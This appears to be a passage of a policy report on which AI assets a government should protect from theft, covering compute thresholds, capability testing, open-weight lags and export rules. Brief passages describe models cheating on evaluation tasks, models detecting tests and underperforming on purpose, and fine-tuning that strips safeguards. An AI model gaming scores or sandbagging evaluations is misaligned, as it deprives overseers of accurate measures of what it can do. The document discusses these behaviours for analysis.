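A company cannot confine its employees, who may leave for a competitor, but it can vet them, limit what each of them knows and remind them of their duties when they leave. In 2025 Congress considered a plan for an AI security playbook that, according to ClearanceJobs, covered insider threats as well as the protection of weights. Naming researchers on a government list would be a bad idea, because foreign recruiters would know whom to approach if it leaked. Officials could list roles instead, such as the engineers who can export weights.

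No official source rates these candidates by security property. The ratings below are a judgement based on the arguments above.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Can its owner enclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, unreleased model | Very important | Important | Matters only to the developer | Fairly well |
| Weights, released closed model | Important | Important | Depends on its users | Partly, since it must stay online |
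| Weights, open-weight model | None left | Important | Matters where users rely on a host | No |
| Algorithmic insights | Very important | Minor | Minor | Poorly |
| Training data | Varies | Important | Minor | Partly |
| Evaluation data | Important | Important | Minor | Fairly well |
| Chips and data centres | A route to the weights | Important | Very important | Yes, apart from power and networks |
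| Supply-chain nodes | Varies | Very important | Very important | Rarely by the AI developer |
| Key staff | Very important | Important | Matters for small teams | No |

### The order to find "critical nodes"

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), is the closest the United States has come to ordering an inventory of this kind. Biden gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to "identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain", working with the Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The office also had to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise these nodes, and the agencies were to reduce the risks. The work was to continue indefinitely.

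Pairing the two lists was sensible, because an agency that knows which assets are important still needs a list of likely attacks to know what to do about them. However, the order covered only foreign actors, which left out floods and domestic criminals, and it did not define a node. The drafters seem to have been thinking broadly, since a separate task in the memorandum, an economic assessment of America's advantages in AI, mentions the design, manufacture and packaging of chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and the electricity for it, and companies large enough to develop frontier models.

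NSM-25 also defined "critical technical artifacts" as information that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" for someone other than the developer. The term covered weights and, in some cases, training data and code, and it left room for different artifacts that future methods of building AI might produce. This definition is a better test for a protection list than a fixed inventory because it is based on how much a thief would save.

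The 180 days ran out on 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's second term. No result is known to have been published. The agencies may have produced a classified one, or the work may have lapsed with the change of government. NSPM-11 rescinded the older memorandum in June 2026, which ended the duty to identify critical nodes but would not have erased any list the agencies had already made. The new memorandum contains no order to identify critical nodes, but it does tell the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize studying foreign technology across the whole AI stack. American agencies therefore now have a clearer public instruction to map other countries' AI than their own.

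Congress has filled part of the gap. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, an enacted provision of the annual defence law, requires security guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries". Such guidance covers how companies can protect assets, but not which assets matter most. A proposed bill is closer to the earlier order. It would require the NSA's AI Security Center to outline the vulnerabilities in advanced AI and its supply chains, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*.

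### Listing models or listing companies

Officials would have to decide whether to list a version, a family or a company, and whether an entry for a model includes its tools. So far, the US government has picked out models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the June directive to Anthropic named Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, under Executive Order 14409 the government designates a model, and the developer then works with officials and selected partners.

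Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing about which developers a safety law should cover, argue for starting with the company. Several of their arguments also apply to protection. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, and nobody has a good rule for when the result counts as a new one. If officials list a specific version, an update may fall outside the entry, but if they have to make a decision about every small update, they will never catch up. A model's abilities also depend partly on the software around it and on how much computing power it has for each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many larger ones at coding and mathematics because it worked through problems before answering.

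Some risks also are not tied to any one model. A developer that guards its weights well can still lose an algorithmic secret or hire a saboteur, and a rule about models would address neither problem. Companies change more slowly than their products, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A firm might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but they expect this to be obvious in so small a group.

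The main argument for listing models is precision. Because the June directive named only two models, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older ones. An order against the whole company could have taken those away too. If an entry on a protection list covers everything a large developer owns, a security team can't tell which servers to guard first, and costly precautions extend to models that hardly anyone would steal. A spending threshold would also miss the ambulance model if a small firm had built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest companies will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the frontier.

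They also discuss a mixed design, in which one powerful model brings the whole company under the rules. A protection list could borrow this design. Officials would list the company and, within its entry, name the models, clusters and research teams that need the most protection. A new version of a listed model would inherit its status until somebody reviewed it. Officials would still have to decide how much of each model to include. To protect against theft, the entry need only cover the weights, because a thief can build new tools around them. To protect integrity and availability, it has to cover the whole service, because the ambulance dispatchers would be just as badly off if the weights were intact but the software that passed calls to the model had failed.

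## Capability as a criterion, and how it is measured

A government can estimate a model's capability from the resources used to train it, or it can test the model itself. An estimate takes little effort, and a developer can make one before training starts. Tests measure capability more directly, but they require skilled staff and a finished model, and the results depend heavily on how the testers run them.

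### Training compute as a stand-in

Training compute predicts capability because of what researchers call scaling laws. Language models trained with more compute make fewer errors when predicting the next piece of text, and models that predict text better tend to do better at other tasks too. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that these links are imperfect and that the link from capability to risk is even weaker. They therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk, though it is a somewhat better measure of capability alone.

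For many language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to correct the parameters. This estimate applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

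Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times as much. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Only the larger of these models crosses the European threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Neither model reaches the 10^26 FLOP at which Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required developers to report to the government. According to Heim and Koessler, the thresholds differ because the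 two governments had different aims. In 2024 the European threshold covered models already at the frontier, while the American one was meant for models nobody had yet built.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. This margin makes no difference to either example, but a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold.

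Officials can check an estimate against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. The European Commission (2025) applies this method to a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which can each do 989 trillion operations a second. At half of peak speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the model with 405 billion parameters would need about 21 million chip-hours. A cloud company would know if it had a customer that large and could confirm the usage without seeing the customer's code or data.

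*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates. A mismatch between them would justify an investigation, as would a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Undeclared training runs are harder to find. According to the study, regulators probably cannot detect them comprehensively without new laws or international agreements, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand records from cloud companies.

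Compute is also especially useful for protection because developers can estimate it before training begins, since large runs are so expensive that they plan them carefully. A spy gains the most time by copying a model on the day its training ends, so security has to be in place before anyone can test the finished model. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers first notify the regulator three to four weeks before training begins, when they have decided how much compute to use. That would give a government some time to help secure the site, though probably not enough to vet many staff.

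### What compute leaves out

After the main training run, developers improve a model by methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. These methods usually add only about 1 percent to the compute, but according to Heim and Koessler, they can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. For the model with 70 billion parameters, that is equivalent to training with between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model below the European threshold might perform like one well above it.

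Heim and Koessler still recommended counting only the main run, because scaling laws describe that run, the rest of the compute was small, and developers would otherwise have to recalculate for every adjusted version. They also expected that better post-training would rarely let a model catch up with one trained on vastly more compute. A year later, the study for the Commission, which Heim worked on, recommended counting all compute that directly updates the deployed model's parameters. By then DeepSeek had spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. The study's researchers acknowledge that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

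A model can also perform better if it spends more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning at greater length or by trying many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The hundredfold difference is an illustration, not a measurement, but neither the European nor the American threshold counted compute spent at run time, so both could miss a model that gains capability this way. They also did not count gains from tools, such as software that lets a model search files, run code and keep notes over a long task.

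Distillation creates another gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP, then trains a small one on its answers. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer need not count the large model's training compute towards the small model's total. It must count the compute used to generate private training examples, including discarded ones, but the small model's total could still be a hundredth of the large model's. This is a poor rule for a protection list, because the small model may contain much of what makes the large one valuable, and its smaller files are easier to steal.

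*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can fine-tune an existing model with less than 1 percent of the compute originally used to train it. Officials who counted only the compute used for fine-tuning would miss nearly all the compute that went into the new version.

The threshold also covers models that are no longer remarkable. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. A government could hardly give priority to all of them.

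### "Or" and "and" in legal definitions

Lawmakers have tried several ways to avoid these problems. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written before Executive Order 14110 was rescinded, compares five definitions from American and European measures. Which models a definition covers depends largely on whether a model has to pass one test or all of them.

An early version of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or any that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much. The second test would also have caught capable models trained with less compute. The final version dropped that test and covered a newly trained model only if it passed 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. As chips became cheaper, a very capable model could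 have escaped the bill because its training had cost too little. A cost threshold makes no sense for a protection list, because what a thief can do with a model does not depend on what its training cost. In a safety bill, it may be a sensible way to spare small firms the cost of regulation.

Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, including its number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk.

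Executive Order 14110 defined the models it covered in two ways. The broader definition described models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The other was the compute threshold, which was meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote detailed technical conditions. The broader definition is closer to what a government worries about, but a company can't easily tell whether its model meets it, whereas checking the threshold takes only a multiplication.

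The legal analysis also considers defining frontier models by how little officials know about them. American chemicals law works roughly like this, treating any substance missing from an official inventory as new and subject to extra checks. A model would leave the category once regulators understood it. A safety regulator might find this useful, but a well-understood model can be just as valuable to a thief as an unfamiliar one.

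A law can state the general definition and leave the details to an agency, which can usually change a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute, though in the United States changing a regulation can still take from several months to several years. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so the analysis advises Congress to explicitly authorize the agency to set and update the definition. These limits matter most if a listing imposes duties on companies. A list that only directs the government's own help would presumably face fewer legal challenges.

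### Testing what a model can do

Officials can test capability directly instead of estimating it from a stand-in such as compute. A general index combines a model's scores on many sets of questions and tasks into a single number. Other tests cover one field, such as the classified cyber benchmark for covered frontier models. Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Field-specific tests should therefore add more than general ones to what officials can already infer from compute.

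The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated attack on a computer network that takes 32 steps to complete. This is more realistic than a set of separate puzzles, because a real attacker who gets stuck halfway may gain little. It also makes the results sensitive to small changes in reliability. If a model must succeed at every step and gets only one try at each, a 90 percent success rate per step means it completes about 3 percent of attacks. At 95 percent per step it completes about 19 percent, and at 99 percent about 72 percent. A modest improvement can look like a sudden leap if testers report only completed attacks, so they should also report the average number of steps the model completed.

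The number of runs matters for the same reason. A model that succeeds in 3 percent of attempts would probably fail all of its first ten, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that it could not do the task. Someone who stole the weights could run it a hundred times, with about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Defenders might notice the failed attempts, but the thief could spread them over many targets.

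Cyber tests are among the easier ones to design, because a program can check whether the attack worked. Testers cannot safely follow a model's instructions for making a pathogen to see whether they work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal for a federal testing regime and finds no agreed way to measure cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear capability, or a model's ability to escape human control. OpenAI proposes that a government testing centre develop the methods later, with the companies whose models it would test. The Commission also expects that outside evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

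### Why one model can have several scores

Even with an agreed test, a model's score depends on how the tester runs it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The scores differed because the runs used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test and reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), got the lower one with its standard harness, which does not favour any developer. The higher score came from a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage the information it was working with.

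Officials should use the standard harness to compare models from different developers. The higher score better indicates what a thief could do with Astra, because the thief could also steal the better harness or build one.

METR, a research organisation, had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it half the time. Its estimates for Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher if these runs count as successes rather than failures. METR also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, so a ranking should not put much weight on the two larger figures. Cheating can also be a sign of capability, because a model that finds a way round a scoring program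 may have a skill that an attacker wants.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave on safeguards such as training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block them. With safeguards on, a test shows what an ordinary customer could do. Someone with the weights can leave out the filters, and Ansari concludes that fine-tuning can remove the controls built into the model. Executive Order 14110 counted a model's dangerous abilities even if its developer had added safeguards. A protection list should do the same, so testers need the developer to switch the safeguards off.

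A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. If it deliberately underperforms, testers will underestimate it. They can make the test look more like real work, but they cannot be certain that the model did not detect it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one. A model that completes an attack under fair conditions is capable of it, but a failure may be due to a poor harness, too few runs or deliberate underperformance.

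### Compute as a filter, tests for the decision

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter, then testing the models above a set threshold to decide how to treat them. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration and carries out a full risk assessment only if they do. Under Heim and Koessler's proposal, a developer whose model crossed the compute threshold would notify the government, protect the model as a precaution and submit it for testing. If the tests showed that the precautions were unnecessary, the developer could drop them.

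*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds, others want to avoid them as poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. It suggests thresholds based on both compute and test results as a possible improvement.

A filter is useful in practice because testers are scarce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of the Commission's evaluation unit when the Commission was about to gain the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the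 threshold as of April 2026. Changes to the AI Act that took effect in July did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

A shortage of testers can also undermine the tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the government had not finished testing it by a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the testing centre's capacity. On a protection list, a model above the threshold should keep its precautionary protection until somebody has tested it.

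Testing will reveal when a model that crosses the threshold is unimpressive, but nobody will test a very capable model that stays below it, so its omission may go unnoticed. The government therefore needs other ways to pick models for testing. It could include every model distilled from one already on the list, and any model whose published scores are surprisingly high for its compute. Security agencies could also nominate models that foreign spies have tried to steal. These additions would probably catch most of the efficient general-purpose models that the threshold misses.

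### Small specialised models

The filter works much less well for specialised models, and biology is the clearest case. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. By July 2024, one model was estimated to have passed it.

Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. They distinguish language models trained on a lot of biological data, such as ESM3, from narrower tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. Researchers have not established scaling laws for the narrow tools, whose performance depends much more on data quality. These tools also take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many laboratories could build one. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000.

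Lowering the general threshold to that level would be impractical, because the government would have to guard even very small models against foreign spies. The Commission lists, for example, a language model with only 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign with the compute needed for common business and academic work, and concludes that thresholds low enough to block the campaigns would disrupt much of that work.

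The American order avoided this by basing its criterion on training data as well as compute. But a developer could keep a model outside that criterion by mixing in enough ordinary text that biological data no longer made up most of the total, without making the model any worse at biology. Officials would do better to ask biologists and the agencies that fund them which tools can do something dangerous that others can't, and then test those few directly, whatever their size. The tests would have to be specific to the tool, because a model that only predicts protein structures cannot answer most of the questions in a general index.

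## Dual-use potential: what another actor would gain from a stolen model

A protection list has to be based on how much a thief would gain over the models it can already get. Even a model that scores well on every test is hardly worth stealing if anyone can download another that is just as good. Suppose two closed models can both break into a bank's network, but one is slightly better at it than the best open-weight model and the other is a year ahead. Both belong on a list of dangerous models, but a thief would gain much only by stealing the second.

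American officials made a similar comparison when deciding whether developers should be allowed to publish weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. NTIA also advised the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it, so that officials would know how long they had to prepare. Someone who stole a leading closed model would have an advantage over users of open-weight models for roughly the same period.

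### Estimating the gain

The estimate starts with who the thief is, because thieves differ in what they could use instead of the stolen model. A criminal gang can download an open-weight model or pay for a commercial one. The developer of a commercial model can refuse the gang's requests, monitor its use and close its account. Stolen weights would let the gang avoid these controls, but so would an open-weight model. A rival developer may have an unreleased model that is better than any model it could download, in which case it would gain less from the theft than the gang would.

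A thief also needs computing power to run the model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. A thief who is short of chips would therefore get less out of the model than its test scores suggest. China as a whole has ample computing power to run one stolen model for espionage, though perhaps not to offer it to the public. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 at about 10 percent, against 72 percent for the United States.

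Cheap alternatives also reduce what a thief would gain from a stolen model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that a long simulated attack by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices. The same number of tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A thief would not pay Anthropic's prices, but it would need similar hardware to run the model. A gang that attacks thousands of badly defended firms might do better with the cheap model, while a spy service with one well-defended target has more use for the most capable one.

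Finally, the gain depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose a model stolen at release is 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model on some index, and open-weight models catch up by 2 points a month. The lead lasts four months at an average of 4 points, for a total of 16 point-months. If the thief instead copies the model four months before release, when it is 16 points ahead, the lead lasts eight months at an average of 8 points, for a total of 64 point-months. The total quadruples because the earlier theft doubles both the average size of the lead and its duration.

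Real harm would build up less evenly than this. A spy service that used its first week with a stolen model to plant hidden access in a ministry's network could keep that access long after comparable models had become common. A short lead is therefore somewhat reassuring if the thief wants to build up an industry, but much less so if the thief needs only one success.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

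In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its general index was 8 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an estimate of about three months in October 2025, so the gap had not shrunk on this measure.

Epoch AI's scores for individual models illustrate such a lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The margins of error for these two scores overlap heavily, so the lag could easily be a month or two longer or shorter. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. An actor who stole GPT-5.5 Pro instead of using Kimi would have gained about 8 points.

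AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to keep to a long plan. The two results give a lag behind closed models of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

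Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with the closed frontier in October 2026 and found a longer, less alarming lag. This doesn't necessarily mean that the gap had widened again, because Barry used a different model and different tests.

| Estimate | Skill tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
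| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that measure, Epoch AI's four months might really be nearly eight. The makers of open-weight models may train more towards public tests than other developers do, which would explain the difference. But the analysis acknowledges that the private tests have a weakness too, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose copies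 may perform worse than the developer's. AISI also used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other capabilities. A model that is only four months ahead at hacking might be two years ahead at designing proteins, so officials drawing up a protection list need a separate baseline for each danger they care about. Even for hacking, an average lag is a poor guide just after a sudden advance. AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's Mythos that partners first received, among the largest jumps it has seen. Both appeared in April 2026, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

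### Mythos Preview in two pairs of hands

The use of Mythos Preview for defence is fairly well documented, thanks to the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access programme. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World (2026), a trade magazine. Cloudflare, which provides a large share of the internet's traffic protection, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

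Raw counts do not show how many of these flaws the partners would have found anyway. A paper summarised in the Romanian news report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (Mediafax) compares 13 of the American partners with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. In that comparison, the partners disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or 36 extra per firm each month. The gain falls to about 40 percent when the partners are compared with 26 large firms from outside China. The smaller figure is probably more accurate because large firms resemble the partners more closely, though Anthropic still chose who took part.

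An attacker needs more from the model than a defender does. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that an attacker must find a flaw and then build an exploit, a method of using the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. A defender who finds the flaw can repair it without building an exploit. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. On one such test, ExploitBench, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 (Mediafax). A thief who stole the model in April 2026 would therefore have gained most in building exploits, which defenders need less than finding flaws.

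A stolen model becomes less useful to an attacker as defenders repair flaws, since a flaw is of little use once everyone has installed the fix. But published fixes can also show attackers where the flaws are. In a controlled test that Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants to exploit this delay therefore doesn't need to steal a model. Stolen weights would help more with flaws that nobody has repaired yet, because the attacker has no fix to work from.

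Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. Two weeks is short compared with the lags in the table. Once the weights were out, the theft of any closed model with similar skills would have mattered less.

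How much a thief would gain now depends on how well the target is defended. The testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 percent of the objectives, compared with 73 percent for a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one organisation's network into another's, Daybreak scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on a better-defended network built by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. No human defenders were watching that network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, stealing Astra would probably help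 an attacker little against an ordinary company but a good deal against a well-defended one.

### What a laboratory trial found

The best evidence on biology comes from tests of people doing laboratory work. In a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

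Those percentages correspond to about four people succeeding in one group and five in the other. The trial found no sign that the models of the time turned beginners into competent virologists, which some people had feared. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because with so few successes, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

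The trial also cannot show what a newer model would do. OpenAI restricted its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 over biosecurity concerns (R&D World), but the restriction is not a measurement of how much the model would help an attacker, and no published trial of the same kind is known to have used models from 2026. The participants were also novices. A state weapons programme has trained scientists, who might gain more from a model because they can tell good advice from bad, or less because they already know most of it.

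Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, but a thief's marginal gain is the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. Even a larger trial with current models would not measure that gain if it kept the same design. Researchers would have to give one group an open-weight model and another the closed model with its safeguards off. If both groups did equally well, the closed model might still be dangerous, but guarding its weights would not reduce that particular danger.

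### An export rule with a moving baseline

The United States once wrote a version of marginal gain into law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule that controlled exports of chips and, for the first time, of some model weights. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes these as the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule gave them their own entry, 4E091, in the list of controlled goods and technologies. According to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

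Weights that a developer had published were exempt, since American export rules do not apply to published technology. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one, according to the National Law Review. The effective threshold was therefore

threshold = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and the training compute of the largest open-weight model

If somebody had published an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would have doubled. A separate test applied to closed models that developers built on open-weight ones. BIS would have controlled such a model only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute behind the largest open-weight model, whichever was higher. With an open-weight model at 2 × 10^26, a developer could have added up to 5 × 10^25 operations without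 needing a licence.

The idea behind the rule is sound, because a government has little reason to guard what everyone can download. But the rule compared models by compute, not capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a figure it labels speculative and one well over the threshold. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released half a year later, took about a hundredth as much compute and scored slightly higher on the index (148.2 against 147.4, a difference within the margin of error). By then, a thief would have gained little general capability from Grok 4 that was not already available for free. Kimi had used too little compute to raise the threshold, however, so Grok 4 would have stayed controlled under the rule. GPT-5 scored higher than either but would not have been controlled at all if Epoch AI's equally speculative estimate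 of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is right.

BIS also tried to stop weights from reaching foreign firms indirectly. Faegre Drinker describes a provision that extended the control to certain weights produced abroad, and a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign firm's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights. These measures apply to companies that do business openly. A thief would ignore them, so export rules can't replace securing the files.

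The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, four months after its publication, before anyone could learn how well the moving baseline worked. A protection list could still use a moving baseline, but it would have to compare models by what they can do with safeguards off rather than by the compute used to train them.

### Stealing the weights or copying the answers

A rival developer can also get a model's abilities by distilling it, which means training its own model on the answers the original gives through its public interface. If this works well enough, stealing the weights would add little, and guarding a released model's files would be the wrong priority for a government.

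Those who think so can point to GLM-5.2. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it performed as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai may have illegally distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, though probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

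Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers some support for the opposite view. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that it beat GLM-5.2, but suggests that distillation may explain the gap with the frontier. This is plausible because closed models refuse many requests for working exploits, so a rival that trains on their answers gets few examples of the skill that worries governments most. The weights contain that skill even if the model refuses to use it. But Moonshot may instead have had fewer chips or other priorities, and one model's weakness is not enough evidence to determine which explanation is right.

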